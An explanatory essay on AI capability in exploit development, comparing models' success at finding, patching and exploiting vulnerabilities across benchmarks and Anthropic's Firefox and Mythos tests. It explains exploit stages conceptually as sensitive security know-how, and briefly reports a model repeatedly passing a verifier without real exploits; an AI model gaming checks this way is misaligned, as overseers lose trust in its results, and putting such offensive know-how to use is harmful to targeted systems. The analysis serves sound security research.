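# Whether AI's lag in exploit development will persist as agentic coding improves

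## What exploit development is and what it means for AI to lag in it

In computer security, exploit development means turning vulnerabilities in software into working attacks, called exploits. A vulnerability is a flaw that could let someone do what the software should forbid, such as reading another user's files. An exploit uses the vulnerability to gain that access or to run the attacker's own code. Criminals and spies write exploits to break into systems, and security researchers write them to find out how much harm a flaw could do.

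Large language models, the AI systems behind assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT, can now do much of this work. In agentic coding, a model plans, runs tools, reads the results and tries again with little human help. Security researchers set models to work on vulnerabilities in the same way. In early 2026 the best models were much better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. The exploitation lag is the amount by which AI models do worse, or succeed later, at building exploits than at finding or fixing the same kind of vulnerability. It favours defenders while it lasts. An attacker needs both a weakness and an attack that uses it, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) points out, whereas a defender can repair a flaw that nobody has exploited.

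### From a memory error to a working exploit

A browser is a good example because its JavaScript engine runs untrusted programs from web pages. Suppose this engine has a use-after-free, a common kind of memory error in which the engine frees a block of memory but later uses the old address, which may by then hold other data.

Discovery means only that a researcher, or a model reading the source code, has noticed that the later instruction can run after the release. The flaw is a zero-day if the browser's maintainers do not know of it, and an N-day once they have disclosed or patched it. An N-day remains useful to an attacker during the patch gap, the time between a fix becoming public and its installation on a given system. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao et al., 2026) notes that 3% of the encrypted sites among the web's million most popular were still vulnerable to Heartbleed, a flaw in widely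 used encryption software, almost two months after its disclosure.

The finder then writes a proof of concept (PoC), an input that triggers the flaw. Here it would be a short script that makes the engine use the stale address, which usually crashes the tab. The finder then knows that the error is real and that a web page can reach it, which is most of what a maintainer wants to know. But a crash doesn't give the finder control of anything, and some flaws never lead to more than a crash.

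To go further, the attacker must make the crash predictable. If the attacker can influence what sits at the stale address, the engine may treat the attacker's data as one of its own objects. That confusion gives the attacker primitives, which are partial powers such as learning where an object lies in memory, or reading and changing memory that should be out of reach. These primitives may still work only inside a confined area, because browsers contain mitigations, built-in defences that make a vulnerability harder to exploit. One mitigation places code and data at random addresses, so that an attacker cannot know them in advance. V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome, also walls off the memory that holds a page's objects. An attacker who gets past these defences can read and write throughout the engine's process.

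Mitigations can undo much of an attacker's work. Wijayadi and colleagues took 20 test tasks in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had built an exploit, then rebuilt the programs with standard protections switched on. The model still triggered 15 of the flaws but completed only two exploits. Failures in the test service and chance differences between runs may explain part of that drop.

Code execution is the stage at which the attacker makes the processor run instructions of their choosing. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes this in a browser as taking over an entire tab. The attacker still can't reach the rest of the computer, because the browser also confines each tab's process in an outer sandbox, and escaping that normally takes further vulnerabilities. Security researchers call the combination of code execution and a sandbox escape a full chain.

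Even then, the exploit may work on one run and fail on the next because memory differs between runs. Reliability matters because an attacker may get only one attempt before the target notices. For the same reason, *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), a test built on known flaws in V8, gave credit for a primitive or for code execution only if the submission succeeded in three rounds with fresh random values.

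Lee and Brumley gave each model 41 such flaws, along with their patches, and recorded how far it got. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 reached the faulty code in all 41 cases, triggered the bug in 24, and built primitives inside V8's isolated memory in 12, but escaped that memory in none. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was not publicly available, achieved code execution on 18, so this was possible within the limits of the test. A pass-or-fail score for code execution would have put Opus 4.7 level with the small Claude Haiku 4.5, which triggered five bugs and built no primitives.

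### What a patch has to do

A patch must remove the flaw and keep the program working. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, recommend checking both automatically. One tool reruns the original trigger on the patched program, and the project's test suite checks whether the patch broke anything. An agent can use such a check, called a verifier, to see whether its attempt succeeded and keep trying until it does.

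Fixing a crash means stopping it while preserving the program's intended behavior, and stopping it is the easier part. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) describes a bug in PHP, a programming language for websites. PHP's function for producing a range of values crashed on certain combinations of inputs. The developers corrected the faulty check that sorted the inputs by type. A cruder patch raises an error unless both inputs are text. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests, but the cruder one also rejects a number paired with a numeral in quotation marks, which PHP is meant to accept.

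Across 112 real bugs, Claude Opus 4.7's patches stopped the known crash in 90.2% of cases and passed the developers' tests for their own fix in 60.7%. So about a third of the patches that stopped the crash fell short of what the maintainers intended, though some of those, like the cruder PHP patch, do remove the danger by sacrificing a feature. The size of the lag therefore depends heavily on the standard used for patches. If a model exploited 30% of the same bugs, patching would be ahead by about 60 percentage points when judged by the crash alone and about 31 when judged by the developers' tests.

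### Three measures of the lag

The lag can refer to any of three quantities. The most direct is the difference between success rates at finding and at exploiting the same vulnerabilities. Wijayadi and colleagues measured it on 100 tasks from real software. They gave agents compiled copies of the old and patched versions of each program, without source code. GPT-5.6 recovered the vulnerability in 88% of tasks and exploited the program in 20%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 85% and 6%, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 64% and zero. The gaps are 68, 79 and 64 points. Kimi K3 has the smallest gap but exploited nothing, so a narrow gap can mean that a model is weak at both tasks.

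This gap is unlikely to reach zero either, because many vulnerabilities cannot give an attacker code execution. ExploitGym, another test of exploit development, estimates that 60–70% of its 898 vulnerabilities allow code execution with the standard mitigations off, according to Epoch AI. By that estimate, even a perfect exploit developer would fail on the other 30–40%.

The second quantity is the number of months between the first model to reach a given success rate at finding or fixing vulnerabilities and the first to reach the same rate at exploiting them. The third is the cost of a successful exploit divided by the cost of a found or fixed vulnerability. The three quantities need not change together. The following figures are invented and describe the best available model on a fixed set of 100 exploitable flaws.

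| | Month 0 | Month 3 | Month 6 | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 20 | 55 | 80 | 95 |
| Flaws exploited | 0 | 5 | 20 | 55 |
| Cost per flaw found | $100 | $75 | $50 | $5 |
| Cost per exploit | – | $800 | $500 | $250 |

Between month 6 and month 12, the difference in success rates shrinks from 60 points to 40, while the cost ratio grows from 10 to 50 because the cost of finding fell faster than the cost of exploiting. The delay also grows, since exploitation reached a 20% success rate six months after discovery did and 55% nine months after. The lag in this table is therefore closing by one measure and widening by the other two. The gap in success rates shrinks partly because discovery has almost no room left to pull ahead once it nears 100%.

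Real results can conflict in the same way. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 40 vulnerabilities for which software companies had paid rewards. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, running the now old Claude 3.7 Sonnet, patched 87.5% of them and exploited 57.5%, a lag of 30 percentage points. But the patching attempts cost an estimated $82 in model use, while the exploit attempts cost $40. Each successful exploit therefore cost about three-quarters as much as a successful patch, which put exploitation ahead on cost. The kind of flaw probably helps explain this. In one case, a web service failed to check who was allowed to delete a project, so the exploit consisted of logging in and sending the deletion request, with no need to corrupt memory or bypass a mitigation.

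### The Firefox test of March 2026

The lag became widely known through work that Anthropic did with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, and published on 6 March 2026. Ben Asher and colleagues at Anthropic chose Firefox because it is complex and has been tested heavily for decades. They first had Claude Opus 4.6 reproduce old Firefox vulnerabilities. It did well, but its training data might have included some of them, so they then had it look for new ones in the current version.

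After twenty minutes the model reported a use-after-free in the JavaScript engine. By the time the researchers had confirmed and filed that bug, the model had produced fifty more inputs that caused crashes. Over two weeks it found 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, which is almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it fixed in Firefox in 2025. The search covered nearly 6,000 source files and led to 112 reports. According to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026), most of the other 90 or so reports were of crashes and logic errors without security importance. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* confirms these counts and adds that some of the lesser findings overlapped with what fuzzing (feeding a program huge numbers of unexpected inputs) turns up, while others were kinds of logic error that fuzzers had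 missed.

*Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes the next step, in which the researchers gave the model the bugs it had found and asked it for exploits. The target was a stripped-down program that runs Firefox's JavaScript engine without the browser, roughly equivalent to a tab without its sandbox. To pass the verifier, an exploit had to read a secret file and write a copy of it elsewhere, which a script in that program should be unable to do. The researchers had to tighten the verifier several times because the model kept finding ways to pass it that did not count as exploits.

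The researchers made about 350 attempts with varying hints, spending about $4,000. Opus 4.6 produced two exploits. Both worked only without the sandbox and other protections, so they would have failed against Firefox as people actually use it. Five other Claude models, including the earlier Opus 4.5, produced none. The researchers concluded that Opus 4.6 was much better at finding these bugs than at exploiting them, and that finding a bug was an order of magnitude cheaper than exploiting it.

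This evidence of a lag has several strengths. The same model did both jobs on the same software, and the flaws were new, so it could not have learned a published exploit for them in training. Bad luck is also an unlikely explanation for only two successes in 350 attempts.

The size of the lag is much harder to say. The test can't show a difference in success rates, because nobody knows how many vulnerabilities Firefox contained, so the 22 finds can't be converted into a rate. The tasks were also unequal, since any flaw in thousands of files counted in the search, whereas an exploit had to start from a bug already on the list. Ben Asher and colleagues tried "dozens of bugs" but did not establish how many were exploitable. A single test also can't measure the lag in months, and the failure of the five other models shows only that success at this task was new. The remaining measure is the cost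 ratio, which rests on two exploits at $2,000 each. The cost per exploit would have been about $1,300 with one more success and $4,000 with one fewer.

The missing protections made the task easier than a real attack, so the count of two understates the lag for exploits that would work on an ordinary user's browser. The budget may have made the lag look wider than it is. A few thousand dollars is not much to spend on a browser exploit, and nobody tested what a skilled attacker could do with the model's help, which is why the researchers call the result a "capability floor". The test did not measure repair. Ben Asher and colleagues rate Opus 4.6 far better at fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them, and they sent Mozilla candidate patches, but Mozilla wrote its own fixes for these bugs and there is no score for the model's patches.

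The researchers also do not know why the model could exploit one of these bugs and not the others. They suspect it was easier because it did not require elaborate arrangement of memory or a second flaw to get past a mitigation. They still thought the gap was unlikely to "last very long". By May, Cheng and colleagues, also at Anthropic, were reporting that Mythos Preview had produced complete exploits against widely used software.

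Forecasters disagree about what held Opus 4.6 back in the other attempts. The model may have been unable to carry a long programming task through to the end, in which case every advance in agentic coding should also shorten the lag. Or it may have lacked knowledge that few people write down, or experience of debugging against live defences. In that case, models could become excellent programmers and still be unable to turn a crash into a working exploit.

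## The case that exploitation follows general coding skill after a short delay

People who expect the lag to close quickly think models will get better at writing exploits as they get better at ordinary software tasks, some months after they get good at finding bugs.

Ben Asher and colleagues forecast in March 2026 that the gap would soon close, but the only reason they gave was the rate of progress. Anthropic offered a mechanism when it announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. The model wrote 181 working exploits in a rerun of the Firefox test where Opus 4.6 had written two. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that Anthropic had not explicitly trained it to write exploits. They said the skill had "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy", which had also made the model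 better at patching. They described exploit writing as a mostly mechanical process of combining well-understood primitives. They noted that most human exploit developers also reuse known techniques, so a model does not need to invent new ones to match them. They saw no reason to expect a plateau.

Thomas Ptacek made a similar forecast on 30 March, between Anthropic's two posts, in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (Ptacek, 2026). Ptacek, who had spent 15 years finding and exploiting vulnerabilities for a living, expected coding agents to transform exploit development abruptly and "within the next few months". He argues that expert attention has been scarce. To attack a browser, specialists had to learn arbitrary things such as how font libraries arrange their memory, and few people would do that for a less glamorous target. He estimates that researchers spend a fifth of their time on computer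 science and the rest on what he likens to enormous jigsaw puzzles. A model has already absorbed a vast amount of source code and the documented classes of bug, and it never gets bored. He expected agents to get through layers of sandboxing as well, because each layer poses the same kind of problem.

Ptacek asked veteran researchers about the forecast, and none disputed its direction, though one at a large software vendor thought layered defences would keep exploits difficult even after bugs became easy to find. Jericho, another security writer, also thought Ptacek was right in *Vulnerability Research Isn't Cooked; It's Burned Beyond Recognition* (2026). But Ptacek's main evidence concerns finding bugs. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic told him how Opus 4.6 had found 500 high-severity vulnerabilities. A short script gave the model the same request for every file in a project, and further runs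 checked whether each reported flaw was exploitable. The result is impressive, but models were already strong at finding bugs, and the account comes from Anthropic, whose forecast Ptacek's essay might otherwise corroborate.

The argument behind these forecasts has four premises:

1. Building an exploit consists of reasoning about a program and trying again when something fails.
2. A machine can check whether an exploit worked.
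3. An agent with such a check can turn more computation into more successes.
4. Training a model to write software gives it the skills that this reasoning and retrying require.

If all four claims are true, exploitation should improve whenever coding does, and the lag should last only until models are reliable enough for the longer job. The claim about coding skills is most open to doubt. If it is false, exploit development would still suit automation, but we could infer little from progress in coding about when it would be automated.

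### Heelan's QuickJS experiment

The most detailed public evidence for the first three premises predates the Firefox test. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, published on 18 January 2026, the security researcher Sean Heelan describes asking agents built on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to exploit a zero-day in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript. Another of his agents, also built on Opus 4.5, had found the flaw. The exploit-writing agents began with a vulnerability report, according to SourcePulse's *anamnesis-release*, a listing of Heelan's published code, so the experiment tested exploitation separately from discovery.

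Heelan set six scenarios that combined different mitigations, restrictions and goals. In some, the agent had to open a command shell, and in others it had to write a file or connect to an outside server. He also forbade some shortcuts, such as writing fixed memory offsets into the exploit. He ran each agent ten times, with a limit of 30 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per run. A full run with Opus 4.5 cost about $30.

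The agents produced more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four, mostly in under an hour each. The flaw had no public exploit, so the agents had to read the source code, use a debugger and experiment until they could read and change the program's memory at will.

For the hardest task, GPT-5.2 had to write a given text to a given file. Heelan had switched on randomised addresses, several other mitigations and a sandbox, and had removed every QuickJS function that deals with files or the operating system. The agent did this by chaining seven function calls. It took just over three hours and 50 million tokens, more than the usual limit, and cost about $50. Heelan was running four agents in parallel, so he puts the true cost nearer $150. He could not find the approach written down anywhere, though he suspected professional exploit developers knew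 it.

He concluded that exploit development was about to become industrialised, so a group's output would depend on how many tokens it could buy rather than how many hackers it employed. He thinks a task can be industrialised if an agent can search for solutions without human help and check them quickly and accurately. As his scenarios got harder, using more tokens kept producing more solutions, and he ran out of budget before he reached the limit of the models' ability.

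However, QuickJS is a much easier target than a browser. It has about a tenth as much code as the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox, and Heelan considers it at least ten times less complex. The agents also relied on known gaps in the mitigations rather than finding new ways to defeat them, though human developers usually do the same. Heelan thought models would probably manage the larger engines soon, but he would not claim so until someone had tried it with enough tokens and succeeded.

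His caution was justified, because success on a small program did not carry straight over to a large one. Opus 4.5 had solved four of the six QuickJS scenarios but produced no exploits in Anthropic's Firefox test. Budget may explain part of the difference, since the Firefox attempts with Opus 4.6 cost only about $11 each.

Heelan's forecast also doesn't cover whole intrusions. An attacker can develop an exploit on a private copy of the target and fail as often as necessary, but one wrong action inside a victim's network may alert the defenders and end the operation. Heelan compares moving through a network to keeping a company's live systems running, where an agent that deletes the main database can't try again. If companies began selling agents that could run live systems unaided, he would take it as a sign that the later stages of hacking were close to automation too.

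### How far automatic checking goes

Heelan's verifier tested, without human judgement, whether an exploit had made QuickJS do something it normally cannot do. In the shell scenarios, his test program waited for a network connection. QuickJS had no way to make one, so if a connection arrived, the exploit had worked.

In this respect, exploitation is easier to automate than patching. A test can catch a patch that breaks a feature, as the cruder PHP patch did, only if somebody has written down what the program is meant to do. An exploit's success doesn't depend on the maintainers' intentions in that way. If checking limits agents, exploitation could eventually catch up with good patching and then overtake it.

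But a poor check is worse than none, because an agent can spend its whole budget satisfying that check. Ben Asher and colleagues had to tighten their check repeatedly. In a later test on Firefox flaws with published fixes, Anthropic again used the JavaScript engine alone, which it says keeps checking "simple and reliable". Both tests therefore show what agents can do in conditions chosen partly because they make results easy to check. Many real targets, such as a hospital device that an attacker cannot buy and copy, would be harder to set up and check.

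### Why a modest gain can look like a jump

Ptacek's sudden step is consistent with the idea that exploitation grows out of gradual improvements in coding, because small gains compound over the course of an exploit. Suppose that an exploit requires ten independent steps and that a model has the same probability *p* of completing each one. The model then completes the exploit with probability *p*¹⁰. Raising *p* from 80% to 95% increases the chance of success from about 11% to about 60%, which is more than fivefold.

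Suppose finding a bug takes two steps of the same difficulty. The step counts are invented, but they show how a lag can appear and then disappear as a single underlying skill improves.

| Success per step | Two-step task | Ten-step task | Ten-step task, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 36% | 0.6% | 6% |
| 70% | 49% | 3% | 25% |
| 80% | 64% | 11% | 68% |
| 90% | 81% | 35% | 99% |
| 95% | 90% | 60% | over 99.9% |

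Opus 4.6 produced two exploits in about 350 Firefox attempts, a success rate of about 0.6%. A model with a 60% chance of completing each step of a ten-step task would finish the whole task at about the same rate, so a score near zero can come from a model that gets most individual steps right. This isn't an estimate of Opus 4.6's reliability, because nobody knows how many steps those exploits needed, and some of the bugs may have been impossible to exploit.

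By the same arithmetic, a model that succeeds half the time needs a success rate per step of about 71% on the two-step task and 93% on the ten-step task. Its failure rate per step therefore has to fall from 29% to 7%, or slightly more than two halvings. If better coding halves the failure rate every four months, exploitation reaches the 50% mark about eight and a half months after discovery. If each halving takes a year, the delay is over two years. The longer chain of steps explains why exploitation would lag, but the lag is short only if the failure rate falls quickly.

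Retries shorten the delay further. If a model has an 11% chance of success per attempt, ten independent attempts all fail with probability 0.89¹⁰, or about 31%, which leaves a 69% chance that at least one succeeds. Without a verifier, however, an attacker would not know which of the ten candidate exploits worked.

Checking each step as the agent completes it saves even more effort. If the agent may retry each failed step once, an 80% chance per step becomes 96%, and the full chain succeeds 66% of the time. That is nearly as good as allowing ten attempts at the whole chain, but it takes about 10 tries at individual steps on average, compared with 28 when the agent restarts from the beginning after every failure. Debuggers make some of these checks possible in real exploit work, for instance by showing whether a primitive reads the memory it should.

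Real attempts are not independent, so retries can help much less. An 11% success rate might mean that the model always exploits 11 bugs out of 100 and never exploits the other 89. Ten attempts at each bug would then still yield 11 exploits. Heelan's results suggest that extra attempts help on at least one target, but we can't tell from them how often extra attempts would help across many bugs.

Dependence between steps can help the attacker. If a model that understands a program completes every step, and one that misunderstands it completes none, then an 80% chance at each step also means an 80% chance at the whole exploit. The assumption that the steps are equally hard is more fragile, because a single step that the model almost never completes would keep its success rate on the whole exploit low, however reliable it became at the other nine.

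### By-product or deliberate training

Some people who expect rapid progress doubt Anthropic's explanation for it. In *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, Beren (2026) suspects that Anthropic trained Mythos Preview directly on cyberattacks and defence using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Beren, who works on training language models, calls his view highly speculative and says he has no inside information. His evidence is that the model's scores rose enormously in security, substantially in software engineering and less in most other fields. In his experience, such spikes usually come from targeted training.

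The number of steps in exploit development could also explain the spike. If a model becomes slightly more reliable at every step, its scores rise most on the longest tasks, and exploit development is among the longest. The scores therefore can't show which explanation is right. Carlini and colleagues' denial that the model was explicitly trained to develop exploits is more direct evidence, though "explicitly" may not rule out security exercises among the general coding tasks Anthropic used in training.

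Beren still expects exploit skill to spread quickly, because he regards cyberattacks as nearly ideal for reinforcement learning. Software to practise on is plentiful, and judging whether an attack succeeded is far easier than carrying one out. In his account, coding ability matters because it gives a model its first occasional successes, without which training has nothing to strengthen. He thought openly available models could probably reach a similar level within a year if their developers built the right exercises.

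Both accounts expect the lag to be short, but they disagree about what would end it. If Carlini and colleagues are right, a laboratory that trains a better coding model will also get a better exploit developer, even if it doesn't want one. Beren's account implies that much of the improvement comes when a laboratory decides to train for exploit development. In that case, coding benchmarks would be a poor guide to when the lag will end, and a laboratory could slow the improvement by leaving exploit exercises out of its training.

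### The laboratory's interest in the answer

Anthropic sells the models whose progress it is forecasting, and a model too dangerous to release is good publicity. Newport argues in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that people should now discount AI companies' own claims almost entirely. Schneier complains in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that the public has seen a "highlight reel" and doesn't know how often the model wrongly reported safe code as vulnerable. Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, adds in the institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin* that Anthropic gave no comparison with existing security tools. She thinks withholding the model supports the company's "safety first" image while preventing outside experts from checking its claims.

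The missing false-alarm rate matters more for finding bugs than for exploiting them, because an exploit that runs and takes control of its target is not a false alarm. But outsiders need to see the exploit run to confirm this, and Anthropic was keeping most of its exploits secret until maintainers had fixed the flaws. Carlini and colleagues published cryptographic fingerprints of some of these exploit documents and promised to release the originals after the fixes. Anyone will then be able to confirm that Anthropic had the documents in April, but not how many attempts failed for each success.

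Some evidence has come from outside Anthropic. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested Mythos Preview and found that it could exploit poorly secured systems. A newer version was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated networks. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks and estimated that the model was seven months ahead of the previous trend in exploit development, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. These checks are not fully independent of Anthropic. For example, Anthropic itself ran the Claude models on ExploitBench, although Cheng and colleagues say the benchmark's creators used the transcripts to verify the results.

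Outside tests can show that a model writes exploits, but not why it learned to. The link between exploitation and general coding progress depends on Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview's exploit skill was a by-product of that progress. Only Anthropic knows what it trained the model on, so outsiders can't verify the claim.

The objection applies less to Heelan's work, because he wrote from outside the laboratories and published his code, prompts and raw data. *AI and Security*, from heise online, contrasts this openness with reports that readers have to take on trust.

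The March forecast has a further weakness as evidence, because Ben Asher and colleagues may already have seen signs of what the next model could do. Anthropic first used an early version of Mythos Preview internally on 24 February, according to its *System Card* (2026), ten days before they predicted that the gap would not last. Such knowledge would make their forecast better informed, but its success would be weak evidence that anyone can predict exploit skill from coding progress. Ptacek may have benefited indirectly, since he had talked to Carlini before he wrote. Heelan's essay is the cleaner test of the reasoning because he published it five weeks before that first internal use.

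## The case that the lag lasts or moves to harder targets

People who expect the lag to last mostly accept that models will keep getting better at programming, but doubt that exploit development will keep pace. Lee and Brumley call the work that follows a crash "an entirely separate skill" that depends on understanding memory layout and exploitation techniques. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) point out in *ExploitGym* that earlier security benchmarks mainly required reasoning about source code. An exploit developer also has to work out what a running program holds in memory at a particular moment, craft inputs within tight constraints and keep making progress over a long task. Better coding may do little for exploitation if it leaves even one of these abilities unimproved.

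### How one weak step holds back the rest

Suppose again that an exploit takes ten independent steps, but one is much harder than the others and succeeds only 5% of the time.

| Success on each of the nine ordinary steps | Success on the hard step | Success on the whole exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 5% | 1.9% |
| 95% | 5% | 3.2% |
| 100% | 5% | 5% |
| 80% | 50% | 6.7% |

If an exploit takes nine ordinary steps that a model completes 80% of the time and one hard step that it completes 5% of the time, perfecting the ordinary steps raises the success rate for the whole exploit to only 5%. Raising the hard step to 50% and leaving the others at 80% brings it to about 7%. Progress in general coding therefore carries over fully to exploit development only if it also improves the hard step.

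Such a bottleneck is hard to spot early on. As the success rate on each ordinary step rises from 80% to 95%, success on the whole exploit rises almost fivefold, nearly as much as if all ten steps were equally hard. Progress slows only later, so rapid gains from a very low base can't show whether a bottleneck exists.

The lag can last only if models keep failing some step for the same reason, because retries can get them past a step they fail by chance.

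In ExploitBench, Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro built primitives inside V8's isolated memory in 51 cases, counting each flaw separately for each model, but got beyond that memory in only two (4%). The failed runs did not cluster at the test's limit of 300 turns, so Lee and Brumley suspect that the models' reasoning, not the turn limit, held them back. But Mythos Preview got beyond the isolated memory in 21 of the 35 cases where it had built primitives inside it, so at least one model already had the ability that the public models lacked in May 2026.

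Sceptics give three reasons why some step in writing exploits might stay hard even as AI gets better at coding: exploit developers publish little of what they know, crashes give little information about their causes, and an exploit has to fit one exact target.

### Unpublished craft

Models learn programming from an enormous public record. Open-source projects publish their code, bugs and fixes, often with the discussion that led to each fix. Exploit developers publish much less, because revealing a new technique helps the software's maker block it. Those who do publish tend to show the finished exploit without the failed attempts.

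Calif, a security research team, applies this argument to Apple's newest computers in its *Apple MIE exploitation challenge*. It published two flaws in macOS and invited people and AI systems to use them to take full control of a Mac running Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE), a set of defences against memory attacks that Apple built partly into the processor. Calif considers this one of the hardest tests for AI-assisted exploit development because the defences are complex, they change quickly, and there is "limited public discussion of exploitation techniques".

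In IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*, Patrick Fussell, who runs simulated attacks for the company, predicts that researchers will move their most advanced work into private groups to keep it out of the next model's training data. He already sees conference speakers describing techniques without releasing the code, and developers giving tools only to people they know. If he is right, new techniques will work for longer, and professionals will gain a larger advantage over everyone else.

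But Fussell's worry also counts against the argument, because he thinks researchers will become secretive in response to how much models have already learned from their published work. He accepts that the basic teaching material will stay public. *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal* likewise credits the jump in models' abilities in early 2026 to published solutions from hacking contests, research papers and conference talks. Scarce knowledge is therefore a better reason to expect a lag on new defences than on the older software that most organisations run.

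If the argument is right, models will do well with documented techniques and badly without them, however good they are at programming. Models that fail on a target should also start to succeed once an expert explains the method. Calif planned to publish its full report after a conference talk in August, which would make it possible to test this on one target. If models still failed after reading a complete account, something other than missing knowledge must have held them back. The argument would also be wrong if models regularly worked out unpublished techniques without expert help, and the evidence so far is mixed.

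### Crashes that explain little

The second argument predates today's models. Rapid7's *Why the Robot Hackers Aren't Here Yet* (2021) observed that fuzzing already produced plenty of crashes automatically, but someone still had to work out how and why each crash happened, and then do further work to write a reliable exploit.

Alisa Esage, an exploit developer who trains other researchers, argued in a conference talk, *Vulnerability Research in the Age of AI* (2024), that finding vulnerabilities depends mainly on recognising patterns, which language models are built to do. She said exploit development depends on "dynamic reasoning in a tight empirical feedback loop", in which the developer forms a theory, tests it, studies the result and revises the theory. She thought models were naturally poor at this for all but simple exploits, and would need another leap in abstract reasoning.

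The loop is slow because each failure reveals so little about its cause. With a use-after-free, the crash comes some time after the mistake, and other parts of the program may have reused the memory many times in between. When an attempted exploit crashes in an unexpected place, the cause could be a misunderstanding of the flaw, the wrong memory layout or a single wrong number.

Some flaws don't cause a crash. A JavaScript engine's compiler turns frequently used code into faster machine instructions, and a mistake there may produce wrong instructions without any visible error. No public model in ExploitBench built a primitive from such a compiler flaw, though several built one from flaws that confuse one type of data with another. Poor feedback may not be the only reason, because exploiting compiler flaws also requires reasoning across several rounds of optimisation. Mythos Preview achieved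 code execution on three of these compiler flaws.

An automatic check on the finished exploit doesn't remove this difficulty, because it shows that an attempt failed but not which part to change. Heelan says a search only works if the model can interpret what it learns and choose a sensible next move. He thought Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 could do this on QuickJS. He and Esage agree on what the work requires, but it is unclear whether models can still do it on much larger programs.

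If Esage is right, agents should succeed less often on tasks that need more rounds of debugging or where each failure reveals less, even when the model knows the technique. Extra computation should also help less on those tasks. Agents that kept solving more hard targets as they got more computation would be strong evidence against her view, as would agents that exploited flaws that don't crash the program about as often as flaws that do. Esage spoke before agents routinely ran debuggers themselves, so the leap she said was necessary may have partly happened already.

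### An exploit has to fit its target

A patch to the source code usually works in every copy of the program compiled from that code. An exploit is much less portable. It may rely on the exact distance between two objects in memory, which can change with the program's version, its settings, or whatever else the computer is doing. It also has to get past the target machine's particular mitigations.

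Lee and Brumley warn that, because of their test's limits, its scores should not be read as the success rate of real attacks. The models worked on one known build of V8 and could study it freely. The test did not measure whether an exploit would still work if the attacker was unsure of the version or if memory differed at the moment of attack. It also did not require the models to evade security software or keep access to the machine afterwards. Wang and colleagues found that switching on standard defences cut success substantially, although models still produced some exploits.

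Matt Suiche gave Calif's challenge to an agent running Kimi K3 and published the agent's account of its first five days in *Calif MIE, Part I* (Suiche, 2026). According to the account, the agent gained partial powers over the kernel, the core of the operating system, but not full control. It attributed this to its test machine, a simulated Mac with too little memory activity to produce the information it needed, and expected a busy physical Mac to supply that information readily. It also took the agent many restarts to recognize that a necessary event might happen only one time in 20 and to write a tool that waited for it.

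That is a model's explanation of its own failure, so it is weak evidence about the cause. If it is correct, the unrealistic environment made the job harder than a real attack would have been, and artificial test conditions can hide a model's ability as well as exaggerate it.

If this argument is right, models should score high against one fixed copy of a program and much lower when the same exploits are run on machines the model has never seen. Giving the model an exact copy of the target should close most of that gap. The argument would fail if exploits written on one machine routinely worked the first time on others. It applies best to unusual equipment and to networks with unknown settings, since an attacker can practise on a private copy of common software.

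### Forescout's tests in 2025 and 2026

Two tests by the security company Forescout show how quickly evidence for a lasting lag can become outdated, and how easily people can misread the change. Forescout ran the first between February and April 2025. It published the results on 10 July, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMs Fall Short in Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation*. In the best-known result, 93% of models failed an exploit development task. Forescout repeated the test in 2026 and reported that half of the models could write working exploits without help.

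Both tests used the same two exercises from a public hacking game, but the two figures come from different exercises. The "half" refers to the easier one, in which a small program copies the user's text into a space that may be too small for it. The 93% refers to the harder one, in which a program prints the user's text in an unsafe way that lets an attacker read and then change the program's memory. Each test also had two tasks in which the model had to identify the flaw in a short piece of code.

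| Share of models that failed | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First finding task | 48% | 0% |
| Second finding task | 55% | 0% |
| Easier exploit | 66% | 50% |
| Harder exploit | 93% | 75% |

The failure rate on the harder exercise fell from 93% to 75%. The 93% is a share of all 44 models in Forescout's 2025 tables, but Forescout normally let a model try the harder exercise only after it had solved the easier one. Fifteen models solved the easier exercise and three of them also solved the harder one, so the failure rate on the harder exercise was 80% among models that had shown they could write an exploit.

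The models also changed. The 2025 group included 16 openly available models, some of them tiny, and 11 that criminals advertised on underground forums. None of the openly available models produced an exploit. For the repeat, Forescout chose updated versions of the previous year's best performers and several strong newcomers, eight models in all. Part of the improvement therefore came from leaving out weak models.

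In Forescout's 2025 tests, a researcher ran the commands, explained errors to the model and steered it away from bad ideas. In 2026, each model worked without that help, as an agent with its own command shell. Forescout had said in its first report that models were still far from writing fully functional exploits on their own. A year later, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 solved both exercises alone.

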